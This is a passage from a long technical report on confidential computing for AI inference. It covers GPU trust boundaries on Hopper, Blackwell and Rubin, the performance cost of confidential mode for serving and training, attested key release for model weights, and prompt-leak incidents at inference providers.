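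NVIDIA's next generation extends the boundary to an entire rack. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its GPUs and processors. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* attributes this to the confidential computing features of Vera, NVIDIA's own processor. Tenants using Hopper and Blackwell trusted Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU, but in a Vera Rubin rack they trust NVIDIA for both. They have one fewer company to trust, but NVIDIA, if compromised, could forge the evidence for the whole system. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers as adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. These reports repeat NVIDIA's announcements, so the evidence for Rubin is weaker than for Hopper and Blackwell,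 which outside researchers have tested.

### The host still routes the traffic on B300

Sharing the switches among several tenants requires setting the routes between their GPUs. On the B300 server, the host does this with a program called Fabric Manager before a tenant's machine starts.

According to Yin and Wang, the tenant can verify the processor's evidence, each GPU's mode and attestation report, and whether the links appear healthy. The tenant cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager created its partition, how the host configured that program, or what routes the switches contain. A tenant with a single GPU connected by PCIe does not depend on any of these.

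Yin and Wang do not demonstrate an attack, and it is uncertain how much harm a hostile host could do with this control. If the host sent traffic to the wrong GPU, encryption should keep it unreadable, provided the tenant's GPUs share keys only with each other. The host could still cut a link, and the volume and timing of traffic might reveal something about the model. Protected PCIe on Hopper has the opposite weakness, because the tenant can attest the switches but the links are unencrypted. B300 is therefore better for a tenant who mainly fears someone tapping the hardware, while a tenant who wants evidence about every component that handles the traffic has a reason to prefer Hopper.

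Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a separate virtual machine that tenants can attest, and signing the routing tables. Nertney's guide already permits a maintenance virtual machine for Fabric Manager, although its instructions describe installing the program on the host. Moving it off the host would be a software change, which is much easier than replacing chips.

### TDISP and the case for keeping devices out

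Even with encrypted NVLink, data from the processor passes through bounce buffers. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is an industry standard for admitting a device to the TEE. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

In the procedure Gu and colleagues describe, the host first contacts a security manager inside the device. A trusted component on the processor's side authenticates the device through SPDM, checks its firmware measurements, and passes the evidence to the CVM, which decides whether to accept the device. Hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts everything on it using the IDE standard. The device can then read and write the CVM's private memory directly, but only the parts the processor has mapped for it.

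The processor and the GPU must both support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through. Blackwell GPUs have the hardware, but software support has again lagged. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for link encryption and device authentication. In May, Yin and Wang still described TDISP as missing from mainstream software.

TDISP removes a copy and a round of software encryption, so its supporters usually emphasise speed, but the security argument may be stronger. With bounce buffers, NVIDIA's developers have to decide which data to encrypt, and Gu and colleagues found fields that the developers had left readable. Under TDISP, the command queues could stay in private memory, and the hardware would encrypt them in transit with everything else. TDISP would also give Linux guests the device attestation that Greg Kroah-Hartman had asked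 for.

The case against direct access is that an admitted device becomes part of the trusted computing base (TCB). Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that the current arrangement prevents a malicious GPU from reaching CVM memory it should not access. A GPU with direct access could abuse any private memory the guest had mapped for it, which might include other customers' prompts or the key that decrypts the weights. Device attestation does not remove this risk, because approved firmware can still have exploitable flaws.

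This objection is weaker for GPUs than for most devices. An attacker who controls the GPU already has the prompt and the weights, so keeping the GPU out of private memory protects only the CVM's other data. Careful mapping can also keep most of that data out of the GPU's reach. A network card, by contrast, only handles prompts that TLS has already encrypted. Giving the card access to private memory would add its firmware to the TCB, and the extra speed would make little difference for text prompts.

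## What isolation costs inference and training software built without it

Until TDISP is available, everything that passes between the processor and the GPU has to go through bounce buffers. Work that stays on the GPU hardly slows down. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication on a B300 in confidential mode ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. But when they served language models under heavy load on the same GPU, throughput fell by 13% to 27%, mostly because developers wrote the serving software for GPUs that exchange data freely with the processor.

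### Cheap, concurrent and asynchronous copies

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. In each round, called a decode step, the CPU decides which requests to continue, copies a few short lists of numbers to the GPU, and tells it which functions to run. The GPU computes one new token for every request in the batch, and the CPU copies the results back. With 128 simultaneous requests, a step took about 20 milliseconds on the B300, so even a few milliseconds of delay per step matter.

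vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, saves time by preparing the next step while the results of the last one are still on their way back. This works only if copies are cheap, concurrent (several can run at once) and asynchronous (the program can request a copy and do other work before it finishes). Yin and Wang tested each property on Blackwell GPUs.

| Property | Test | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
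|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Sustained copying to the GPU | 55 GB per second | 11 GB per second |
| Concurrent | Time per 32-byte copy from the GPU, with 1 queue and then with 16 | 17, then 13 microseconds | 40, then 39 microseconds |
| Asynchronous | Processor thread during a "non-blocking" copy | Free to continue | Blocked until the copy ends |

Copies take longer because the processor has to encrypt the data and place it in shared memory. Yin and Wang estimate a fixed setup time of about 330 microseconds per copy, which they inferred from timings inside the CVM. That figure cannot apply to every copy, since their own 32-byte copies took 40 microseconds.

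Copies also have to wait for one another, because all copies from one CUDA context (the working state a program sets up on the GPU) share a small pool of encrypted channels. Throughput therefore improves with more contexts but not with more queues within a context. Yin and Wang reached 34 GB per second with several processes copying at once.

Under confidential computing, a thread that requests a non-blocking copy of the GPU's results still has to wait while the processor fetches them from the bounce buffer (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). The blocking is easy to miss because the request still succeeds.

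Verma and Drean also found that pinning memory, a standard way to speed up copying, slows it down in confidential mode. Pinning fixes the memory's location so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly. On a B300, confidential mode reduced copy speed from 56 GB per second to between 4 and 11 for pinned memory, but only from 19 to 15 for ordinary memory.

### How a scheduling optimization becomes a loss

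Yin and Wang ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on one B300, with and without vLLM's overlapped scheduling.

| Scheduling, with 128 simultaneous requests | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapped steps (vLLM's default) | 4,522 tokens per second | 3,550 tokens per second |
| One step at a time | 4,153 tokens per second | 4,104 tokens per second |

Overlapping copies in vLLM saves about 3 milliseconds per step in ordinary mode but adds about 4 in confidential mode, where the copies still run one at a time and coordinating the queues still takes time.

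Turning off the overlap takes one command-line flag and recovered 57% of the lost throughput. Confidential mode was then only about 1% slower than an ordinary GPU with the overlap also off. It was still 9% slower than an ordinary GPU with the overlap on, which is how an operator without confidential mode would run it. In a later series of runs, the flag recovered only 22% of the loss at 128 requests and none at 512.

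A patch of about 30 lines did better by moving the blocked copy to a separate worker thread, so the main thread can start the next step. At 512 simultaneous requests, throughput rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in ordinary mode. That is 92% of ordinary throughput, but it closes only about half the gap, whereas Yin and Wang's abstract says the patch recovers up to 92% of the gap. Phala, where both work, describes the same run more accurately as within 8.3% of ordinary speed. Yin and Wang call the result "qualified" because they had to return the server before they could repeat it. On an H200, a Hopper GPU, the same idea raised throughput by 6% to 7%.

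Finding the cause was harder than writing the patch. In a profile of the program, nearly all the added time came from 1,138 calls that allocate memory and copy small lists to the GPU, each of which took 44 times as long as in ordinary mode. But patches that combined some of these copies or reused the memory shortened a 30-millisecond step by at most one millisecond. The calls were probably slow because they were waiting behind other transfers, which would explain why only changing the schedule helped.

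On the H200, confidential mode cancelled the benefit of overlapping but did not make overlapping harmful. Yin and Wang's explanation is that a faster GPU shortens everything except the copies, so the copies take up a larger share of each step. The same workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, although the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM.

### Loading models and moving cached text

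Model loading has the same problem on a larger scale. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier research on Hopper in which confidential mode slowed swapping between models. On Yin and Wang's B300, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model. Their best version took 8.4 seconds. It opens eight CUDA contexts before loading, copies through all of them in parallel, and then closes them.

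Confidential mode probably doesn't cause most of the 287-second loading time. The model's files total 59 GiB, which even the slow encrypted channel could carry in about six seconds at its measured speed. An existing fast loader, not designed for confidential computing, cut the time to 36 seconds, and that reduction is about 90% of the total saving. Yin and Wang report no loading time for ordinary mode, so the slowdown caused by confidential mode is unknown. The improvement still helps operators, who can start a replacement server in seconds instead of minutes.

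A model's KV cache stores intermediate results so that the model can continue a text without recomputing them. When the GPU runs short of memory, a serving program can also copy parts of this cache to CPU memory and restore them later. In a test that restored 1.1 GiB per request, confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off overlapped scheduling cut the wait to 413 milliseconds. In a separate test on the RTX PRO 6000, vLLM cut the wait from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds by moving only the parts of the cache that had been useful at least twice.

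### A decode step with 181 launches

Sending commands to the GPU also takes longer in confidential mode, because they travel over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this on B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using a small test program that imitates a language model's decode step. The program has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus a final one that produces the output, so the processor sends about 181 commands, or launches, per step. One launch took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

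The whole step went from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, an increase of 3.7 milliseconds. The launches explain part of it:

181 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

Asad and Grunseid do not account for the remaining 40% of the increase, about 1.5 milliseconds. Launches may take longer in a full decode step than when measured alone. An average of about 20 extra microseconds per launch would explain the whole increase, and the researchers measured about 31 microseconds per launch on a confidential server with eight GPUs.

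A CUDA graph removes most of this overhead. The program records the sequence of launches once, and the processor replays it with a single command. With the entire step in one graph, confidential mode added only 89 microseconds, or 4%.

Real serving programs rarely capture a whole step this way. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 launches per step by Asad and Grunseid's estimate. With eight requests at a time, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to each step and reduced throughput by a third. The calculation they show gets the number of launches by dividing the added time by 12 microseconds per launch, so it doesn't independently confirm that launches explain the added time, although they treat it as confirmation.

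Overlapped scheduling caused a similar loss in SGLang. Confidential mode reduced the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 34% to 39% and cut the time the GPU was busy from 74% to 57%. A provider that loses 39% of its throughput needs 64% more GPUs to serve the same customers. With NVIDIA's patches, which also move the blocked copy to a worker thread, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU ran within 1% of ordinary speed in most tests. A much larger model lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

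These low figures assume fairly long answers. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens but 14% for answers of 256. Reading the prompt requires a burst of encrypted traffic between the GPUs, and this overhead is a larger share of the total work when the answer is short. A 200-word summary of a long contract may come close to the 14% loss. The loss also depends on how the provider divides the model among GPUs. With 32,000-token prompts and short answers, it was 14.5% for one model whose GPUs shared the work of each attention layer, and 1.9% for another whose GPUs each handled attention for separate requests.

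### Copies or launches

Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown in confidential mode to copies, not launches, because running without CUDA graphs slowed the B300 equally in both modes. But on the same type of GPU, Verma and Drean found that a launch took 7.4 microseconds in ordinary mode and 26 in confidential mode, and that turning off CUDA graphs raised the slowdown by a further 25 to 35 percentage points. Launches therefore take longer in confidential mode on the B300, even if they weren't the main cause of the slowdown in Yin and Wang's test.

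The number of simultaneous requests explains much of the disagreement. Asad and Grunseid's ordinary decode step took 4.5 milliseconds with eight requests, so 2.3 milliseconds of extra launch time added about 50%. In Yin and Wang's test with 128 requests, the same delay would have added about 10% to a 21.5-millisecond step, and the GPU could have hidden part of it by running launches already in its queue. Both teams found that overlapped scheduling works less well when a copy blocks the main thread, and both fixed this with a worker thread.

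Results differ more on how much performance is still lost after the repair. Yin and Wang still lost 8% in their best run, while Asad and Grunseid lost less than 1% on one GPU, probably in part because they used a different serving program with more extensive patches. Verma and Drean also reduced the slowdown to about 1% with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own serving program, after NVIDIA had adapted it. Schambach and colleagues lost 35% to 63% on an H200 with a much older version of TensorRT-LLM. The GPUs and models differed too, but a buyer seems to need to know the software version as well as the chip.

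NVIDIA's own test on B300s falls between these results. Using a patched version of SGLang, NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on a model with 397 billion parameters, although it advertises "98%" of normal performance. The ordinary-mode baseline left out an option for faster communication between GPUs, so the figures may understate the loss.

Most of these results come from single runs. Yin and Wang ran each main B300 test once, so they draw conclusions only from large effects. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main four- and eight-GPU tests five times, but estimate that their single runs vary by about two percentage points, as much as some of the losses they report. An early run showed a 16% loss on a task where the true figure was 2%, because a previous test had left the GPU in a bad state.

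All the Blackwell figures come from companies that sell confidential computing: Phala, Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid), Tinfoil (Verma and Drean) and NVIDIA. They have little reason to exaggerate the losses on unmodified software, so the high figures are easier to believe than the low ones. The sales material deserves more caution, because Phala's *Confidential LLMs* advertises an overhead below 5% on H100 and H200 GPUs, while Yin and Wang's own H200 test measured an 11% loss with vLLM's default settings.

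### Training and traffic between GPUs

Training involves fewer small copies than inference but much more communication between GPUs. On eight B200s, isolation lengthened one training step for a 41-billion-parameter model from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. Steps for a second model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, took 11% longer. Asad and Grunseid summarise the slowdown as 10% to 13%, but with FP8, a less precise number format, the first model's steps took 24% longer. FP8 speeds up the arithmetic without reducing communication between GPUs, so communication takes up a larger share of the step.

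They attribute the whole increase to NVLink encryption, which reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18% in their tests. Verma and Drean's results suggest that encryption explains only part of it. They lost 18% of training throughput on eight H200s, whose NVLink traffic is unencrypted, and 21% on eight B300s with a different model. Each exchange between GPUs took roughly 10 to 15 microseconds longer on both generations. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to a fixed setup step in NVIDIA's closed firmware, which they could not inspect.

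Isolation can slow fine-tuning proportionally more than full training. With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, throughput fell by about 30% on the B300s and 32% on the H200s. LoRA needs less computation per step but still requires much of the same coordination, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of each step.

In confidential mode, Blackwell also loses a function called multicast, which lets the NVSwitches add up partial results from several GPUs and send back the total. In this mode, Blackwell's switches lie outside the trusted boundary and receive only encrypted data. The encrypted links let tenants share a server, but each tenant's GPUs have to do the addition themselves. Hopper keeps its switches inside the boundary and retains the function.

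Using fewer GPUs per model reduces all of this communication overhead. In Asad and Grunseid's repeated tests, four GPUs in confidential mode delivered about 97% of the throughput of eight, with about half the percentage loss. The model they tested uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token, so a denser model might benefit more from the extra GPUs.

### The tools developers lose

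Confidential mode also disables tools that developers use to find performance problems. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still runs but can't trace GPU activity, which NVIDIA blocks because a detailed trace could reveal protected data. Yin and Wang propose such tracing as the next test of their explanation, but they would have to do it outside normal confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid used the GPU's debug mode for some traces and kept those runs out of their speed results because tracing slows the program. An operator can trace test data this way, but not customers' prompts.

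CUDA's event timers become unreliable in confidential computing mode because NVIDIA restricts precise timing to prevent side channels. The timers can even return negative durations. Serving programs use them at startup to compare versions of a function and choose the fastest, so bad timings can leave a server running a slow version without any error message. NVIDIA's patch reads a different clock on the GPU instead.

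Large services also lose a fast network path. Without confidential mode, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, using a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. Some services process prompts on one server and generate answers on another, and they use this feature to move the KV cache between the two. Confidential mode blocks the feature, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect, but Chrapek and colleagues cite 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second without protection.

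### When a processor is cheaper than a GPU

A company with a small model could avoid all these problems by leaving out the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that a processor with TDX can produce tokens more cheaply than a GPU when requests are few. They divided each machine's rental price by the number of tokens it produced. For the processor, they used Google's spot prices, which are discounted rates for spare capacity, and assumed 128 GB of memory. Memory was a large fixed cost, so adding cores made each token cheaper until throughput levelled off at about 32 cores. Prompt length mattered even more than the number of requests. With four requests at a time, doubling the prompt length turned the processor's 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

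The processor needs tuned software too. The best results came from Intel's extension to PyTorch, which uses matrix circuits built into recent Xeon chips. vLLM was 50% slower on the same processor. A setting that divides the processor's memory into zones, normally helpful for AI, raised the overhead of confidential computing from about 5% to 42%.

These prices apply to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and an H100 that lost little speed in confidential mode. If the GPU's software lost as much speed as Schambach and colleagues measured on the H200, the CPU would compare better. Larger models favour the GPU. The 70-billion-parameter version, spread over two CPUs, took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which was too slow to keep up with a human reader by the researchers' standard. A law firm running a small model for a few staff might save money with a CPU, but a provider with hundreds of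 simultaneous users probably would not.

### What software can recover

The table separates the losses that a serving team can reduce from those that depend on hardware or on NVIDIA.

| Source of the loss | What a serving team can do | What would remove the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A copy blocks the main thread | Use a worker thread, or turn off overlapped scheduling | TDISP |
| Launches take longer | Record them in CUDA graphs | Changes to NVIDIA's driver or firmware |
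| Slow copying to the GPU | Keep data on the GPU; use several contexts for large transfers | TDISP |
| Each exchange between GPUs takes longer | Divide the model among fewer GPUs | Probably a firmware change |
| NVLink encryption reduces bandwidth | Divide the model among fewer GPUs | Faster encryption hardware |
| No multicast on Blackwell | Rewrite functions that need it | Switches inside the trusted boundary |
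| No direct network access to GPU memory | Avoid moving the KV cache between servers | TDISP on both the GPU and the network card |
| No GPU profiling | Profile the processor's side, or use debug mode with test data | Nothing planned, as the restriction is deliberate |

None of the studies reports how many hours the repairs took. The code changes are small. Yin and Wang's scheduling fix takes one flag or about 30 lines, and Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU results took three changes. Diagnosis probably took longer than writing the code. Yin and Wang describe five patches that failed before one worked, and Asad and Grunseid collected their data over several weeks.

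Most companies won't have to repeat that work if the developers of serving programs adopt the fixes, just as one group of developers can harden Linux drivers for everyone. But adoption was incomplete in mid-2026. NVIDIA's test relied on two proposed code changes, one to SGLang and one to a library that SGLang uses. Verma and Drean had only begun to adapt vLLM, reducing the overhead for one model by 40% in some experiments. Until the fixes are in standard releases, a company has to maintain the patches itself or accept a larger performance loss.

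Verma and Drean conclude that this falls short of the "lift and shift" that NVIDIA promises. An unmodified program runs correctly in confidential mode, so a team can move it first and tune it later. But a company that budgets for a 3% loss when it buys GPUs could find its unmodified software losing ten times as much. It would then have to buy more hardware or change the software on a system already in use.

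## Deciding who holds the keys, who builds the code and where encryption ends

The model's weights reach the server encrypted, and a service must control which programs get the decryption key. The model owner and the service provider choose where this key service runs, who compiles the program that receives the key, and where the lawyer's prompt is decrypted. A bad choice can expose the weights or the prompt even if the hardware works perfectly.

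### From encrypted weights to readable ones

The model owner encrypts the weights before uploading them, usually with two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key encrypts, or wraps, the data key. The second key stays in a key management service, which uses it on behalf of authorised programs but never releases it. The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.

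To make the weights readable, the trusted execution environment (TEE) has to obtain the data key through attested key release. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic works roughly like this:

1. The host starts the TEE and passes it the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key.
2. The program in the TEE generates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
3. It opens an encrypted connection to the key service. The host relays the traffic but cannot read it.
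4. It sends the wrapped data key and an attestation that includes the temporary public key.
5. The key service checks the attestation's signature and compares the measurement with its policy.
6. If both are right, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The program decrypts the data key, then uses it to decrypt the weights into protected memory.

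The hardware signs the temporary public key as part of the attestation. Otherwise, the host could take a genuine attestation, substitute its own public key and receive a data key that it could decrypt.

The program is a general loader that can run many different models. It contains no secrets, so anyone may read it, and a stolen copy is useless without the data key.

The policy in step 5 can tell two programs apart only if their attestations differ. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem on Kubernetes. The company encloses a whole Kubernetes machine in one confidential virtual machine (CVM). The attestation covers the software present at launch, but the containers start later, so two different containers on the same machine have identical attestations. Under a policy based on launch measurements alone, any container could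 fetch a key meant for another.

Confidential AI therefore also checks which container image is requesting the key and which arguments it started with. The same image with different arguments gets the encrypted weights but no key. The arguments matter because a single one might turn on logging or open an administrative port. The container's identity cannot come from Kubernetes' central control software, which is outside the boundary and could supply a false one.

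### Where the key service runs

If a key service holds the key, an attacker with permission to use it can read the weights without stealing it. Anyone who can edit the service's policy can grant that permission.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a model owner who keeps everything on Amazon's cloud and has an administrator account stolen. The thief finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key protects them. The thief then adds a rule to the key policy that lets their own account decrypt, asks the key service to unwrap the data key, and decrypts the weights on any computer. The thief doesn't need to attack the TEE or forge an attestation, because the new rule doesn't require one.

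The owner can avoid this by running a key service on a separate machine, perhaps with a different cloud provider. Because the keys are then stored apart from the weights, a stolen cloud account yields only encrypted weights. The owner's machine has administrators too, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the benefit when they write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. The owner's engineers also have to protect the keys, secure a connection across the internet and validate attestations correctly. If they make a mistake in validation, a malicious program could pass as the approved one.

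The key service can also run inside a TEE, which generates the key and never releases it in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's recommendations for securing model weights effectively require this for the models most dangerous to lose. This option is the hardest to operate. Some enclaves based on virtual machines have no permanent storage, so a restart would erase the key, and the operator has to keep an enclave running at all times. Updating the key service is also awkward, because each new version has a new measurement and the old version needs a rule for handing over the key. Whoever approves new versions then has much the same power as the administrator who could edit the policy.

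| Where the key service runs | What a thief needs, besides the encrypted weights | What the owner has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | An account that can edit the policy, or control of the provider's key service | Little, as some providers' key services already check attestations |
| Owner's own machine | Control of that machine | A secure key server that validates attestations |
| TEE | A flaw in the TEE or its code, or the power to approve a new version | The same, plus a way to survive restarts and updates |

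How much it matters who holds the keys depends on whom the owner already trusts. A customer of AWS Nitro Enclaves already relies on Amazon for isolation, so moving the keys elsewhere mainly protects against stolen accounts. A customer who chose Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to avoid trusting the cloud provider would be trusting it again by using its key service.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. Keeping it offline would suit a few servers that run for weeks at a time but would be impractical where machines are added and removed as demand changes.

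### Letting every party check the code

Once the key service approves a program, the weights are only as safe as that program. The model owner needs to know that the program won't copy the weights out of the TEE, and the lawyer needs to know that it won't store the prompt, which the provider has also promised its customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the source code. If only the model owner and the provider can see the code, the lawyer still has to trust them.

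The TEE runs a compiled version of the source code, so the parties can't rule out hidden functions just by reading the source. A model owner who compiles the program could add a function that records prompts, and a provider who compiles it could add one that leaks weights. An intruder on the build machine could add either without anybody noticing.

A reproducible build solves this problem because anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. One party publishes the file, and the others build their own copies and compare. They can then calculate the measurement that a genuine TEE should report. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the container and the enclave image, because even a different timestamp in one file changes the measurement. Where this isn't practical, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program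 with its source, or relying on a third party that has already checked it.

These checks apply to one version, and a provider may release a new one every week. Willison (2024), writing about Apple's AI servers, asks how to ensure that a later code change does not break the privacy of a system that experts have already audited. One answer is a public log of every version's measurement. The log's operator signs a hash computed from all the entries, so nobody can remove or alter an old entry without changing the hash. The user's device sends data only to machines whose measurements are in the log. A provider can still release a malicious version, but it has to publish that version where auditors can find it, so it cannot secretly run a special version for one lawyer.

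Such auditing has had mixed results so far. Miller recounts that teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, has published reviews of every NEAR AI image since July 2026. In August, its reviewers noted that SGLang, the program that served the models, required no password for its control functions. In September, they added that only NEAR AI's own proxy stood between those functions and outside requests. They missed the two flaws, one of them in that proxy, that an attacker combined in November. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have observed requests on the server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode.

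Publishing the code led to a warning three months before the attack, but the password was still missing when the attacker arrived. Volunteers do most of the checking. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that NEAR AI and Phala build on, and of no bug bounty that covers private inference providers.

### Why old versions must lose access

Fixing a flaw like NEAR AI's changes the program's measurement, just as a kernel update does, so the operator must add the new measurement to the key policy and remove the old one. Otherwise, a hostile host can start the old version, whose attestation is still genuine, and use the known flaw to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack.

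Operators have reasons to delay removing the old version from the list. If the policy changes before they finish upgrading a large fleet, any server that restarts with the old version will be unable to load its model. Keeping the old version on the list also lets them return to it if the new one fails. However, the known flaw remains exploitable while the old version is still allowed.

Removal also does not help once an attacker has obtained a key. The owner can encrypt the weights again with a new key, but the attacker can still use the old key to decrypt any encrypted copies they made earlier. Using a different key for each deployment limits how many copies one stolen key can open.

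A public log keeps a record of every old version of the code, so the user's device cannot rely on the log alone to decide which versions may receive a prompt. It also needs a list of versions that the provider has withdrawn. Debugging versions should never receive prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave running in debug mode can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too.

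### Dragos and the promise of zero data retention

Most inference services protect prompts with a promise instead of a TEE. Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenAI, for example, announced this option for its most advanced models in August 2026, according to *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

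Dragos tested such promises across the industry by planting credentials in prompts. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported that attackers had breached three providers and stolen prompts, and that providers had ignored zero-retention settings. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. Dragos sent the prompts between July and November. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. Real customers' requests were passing through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those as well.

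Zero retention could not have prevented this theft. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". An intruder can copy prompts as they arrive, even if the provider deletes each one after answering it.

Other leaks did involve stored data. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that Together AI had kept samples of customers' prompts from June and July for software testing. One of the company's AI coding agents published a credential by mistake, and an intruder used it to download the samples, which included five of the planted credentials. According to Constantin, Dragos also found that resellers and a Chinese AI laboratory had used planted secrets, in some cases without any break-in.

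OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that 125 endpoints, each one provider's access point for one model, had lost their zero-retention status. OpenRouter removed some endpoints as a precaution, so the number is not a count of broken promises. The three providers it dropped may not be the three that Dragos found breached. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter had not named the dropped providers by 1 December. Miller lists them as apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, but not Together AI, even though it had a leak.

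End-to-end encryption would have helped against several of these failures. A reseller that forwards encrypted prompts can't read them or sell their contents, and an intruder on the host sees only ciphertext. Encryption would not have helped against an attacker inside the TEE, as at NEAR AI. It also relies on the program inside the TEE not to save samples of the prompts it decrypts.

### Ending encryption at the front end or in the TEE

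A provider that decrypts prompts on its front-end server can still protect the weights, but it can read the prompts. In the end-to-end design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the lawyer's device first checks the TEE's attestation, then encrypts the prompt with a public key from the attestation. Only the program in the TEE can decrypt the prompt. The device can instead use a key service that lets only the approved TEE decrypt the prompt, but the lawyer then has to trust whoever runs that service.

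An existing service usually assumes that its front end can read everything. The table shows what has to change when it no longer can.

| Function | With encryption ending at the front end | With encryption ending in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | Can use the content of the request | Uses only what travels outside the encryption, such as size and account |
| Caching | Any server may store prompts and partial results | Stays in protected memory, or uses a key that only approved TEEs can get |
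| Logging | May record prompts and answers | Records only approved details, such as token counts and error codes |
| Debugging | An engineer can log in and replay a failed request | An engineer has to reproduce the fault with test data |

Load balancing becomes harder because the device has to encrypt the prompt before it knows which server will be free. If every TEE shares one private key, any of them can answer, but a break-in at one exposes the prompts sent to all. If each TEE has its own key, a break-in exposes less, but the device has to choose a server in advance and encrypt again if that server fails. As a middle option, Apple's devices encrypt each request for a small group of servers.

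Caching conflicts with this kind of routing. Suppose the lawyer asks a follow-up question about the same contract, and 20 servers each keep their own cache. If the load balancer chooses at random, the question has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the server that has already processed the contract. Otherwise, another server must process the whole contract again. The device could attach a random label to the conversation, outside the encryption, so that the load balancer sends each question to the same server. But the provider could then see which requests belong together, and an attacker who controlled that server would get the whole conversation.

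Logging and debugging habits have to change along with the software, because engineers can no longer look at a customer's prompt to find out why an answer failed. Apple, as quoted by Gruber (2024), says it left remote login and interactive debugging out of its AI servers and that nobody can switch them into developer mode. Phala's breached server, by contrast, was running in a developer mode. Any misuse monitoring that reads prompts also has to move inside the TEE.

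Adding end-to-end encryption to a service with middlemen can leave gaps between the old parts and the new. Venice resells private inference from other providers, and its server passes encrypted prompts on to their TEEs. Miller describes a flaw that the researcher KTibow reported in November 2026. The TEE encrypts its answer with a public key that arrives unencrypted alongside the prompt, and Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part of every request. A dishonest employee, or anyone who broke into the server, could substitute their own key and read the answers. Putting the key inside the encrypted prompt would close this gap. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

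When a lawyer uses a web browser, the code that checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt arrives with the provider's web page, so the provider could send one customer a page that skips both steps. An app from a different company, or a check built into the operating system, avoids relying on the provider, which these steps are meant to keep out.

### Four services compared

Apple, Google, Meta and Cohere all say that they cannot read the prompts their protected services process. They started from different positions.

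| Service | Where prompts become readable | How outsiders can check the code | Relation to existing products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Attested servers, run by Apple or, since 2026, Google | Apple publishes every production version, and devices refuse any other | Designed around the boundary |
| Google's Private AI Compute | A sealed environment on Google's own chips | Devices check attestations | New service for existing Gemini models |
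| Meta's Private Processing | CVMs run by Meta | A third party keeps a log of measurements | New service for AI features in WhatsApp |
| Cohere's Model Vault | CVMs with GPUs in confidential mode | Attestation now, source code planned | Option added to a product already on sale |

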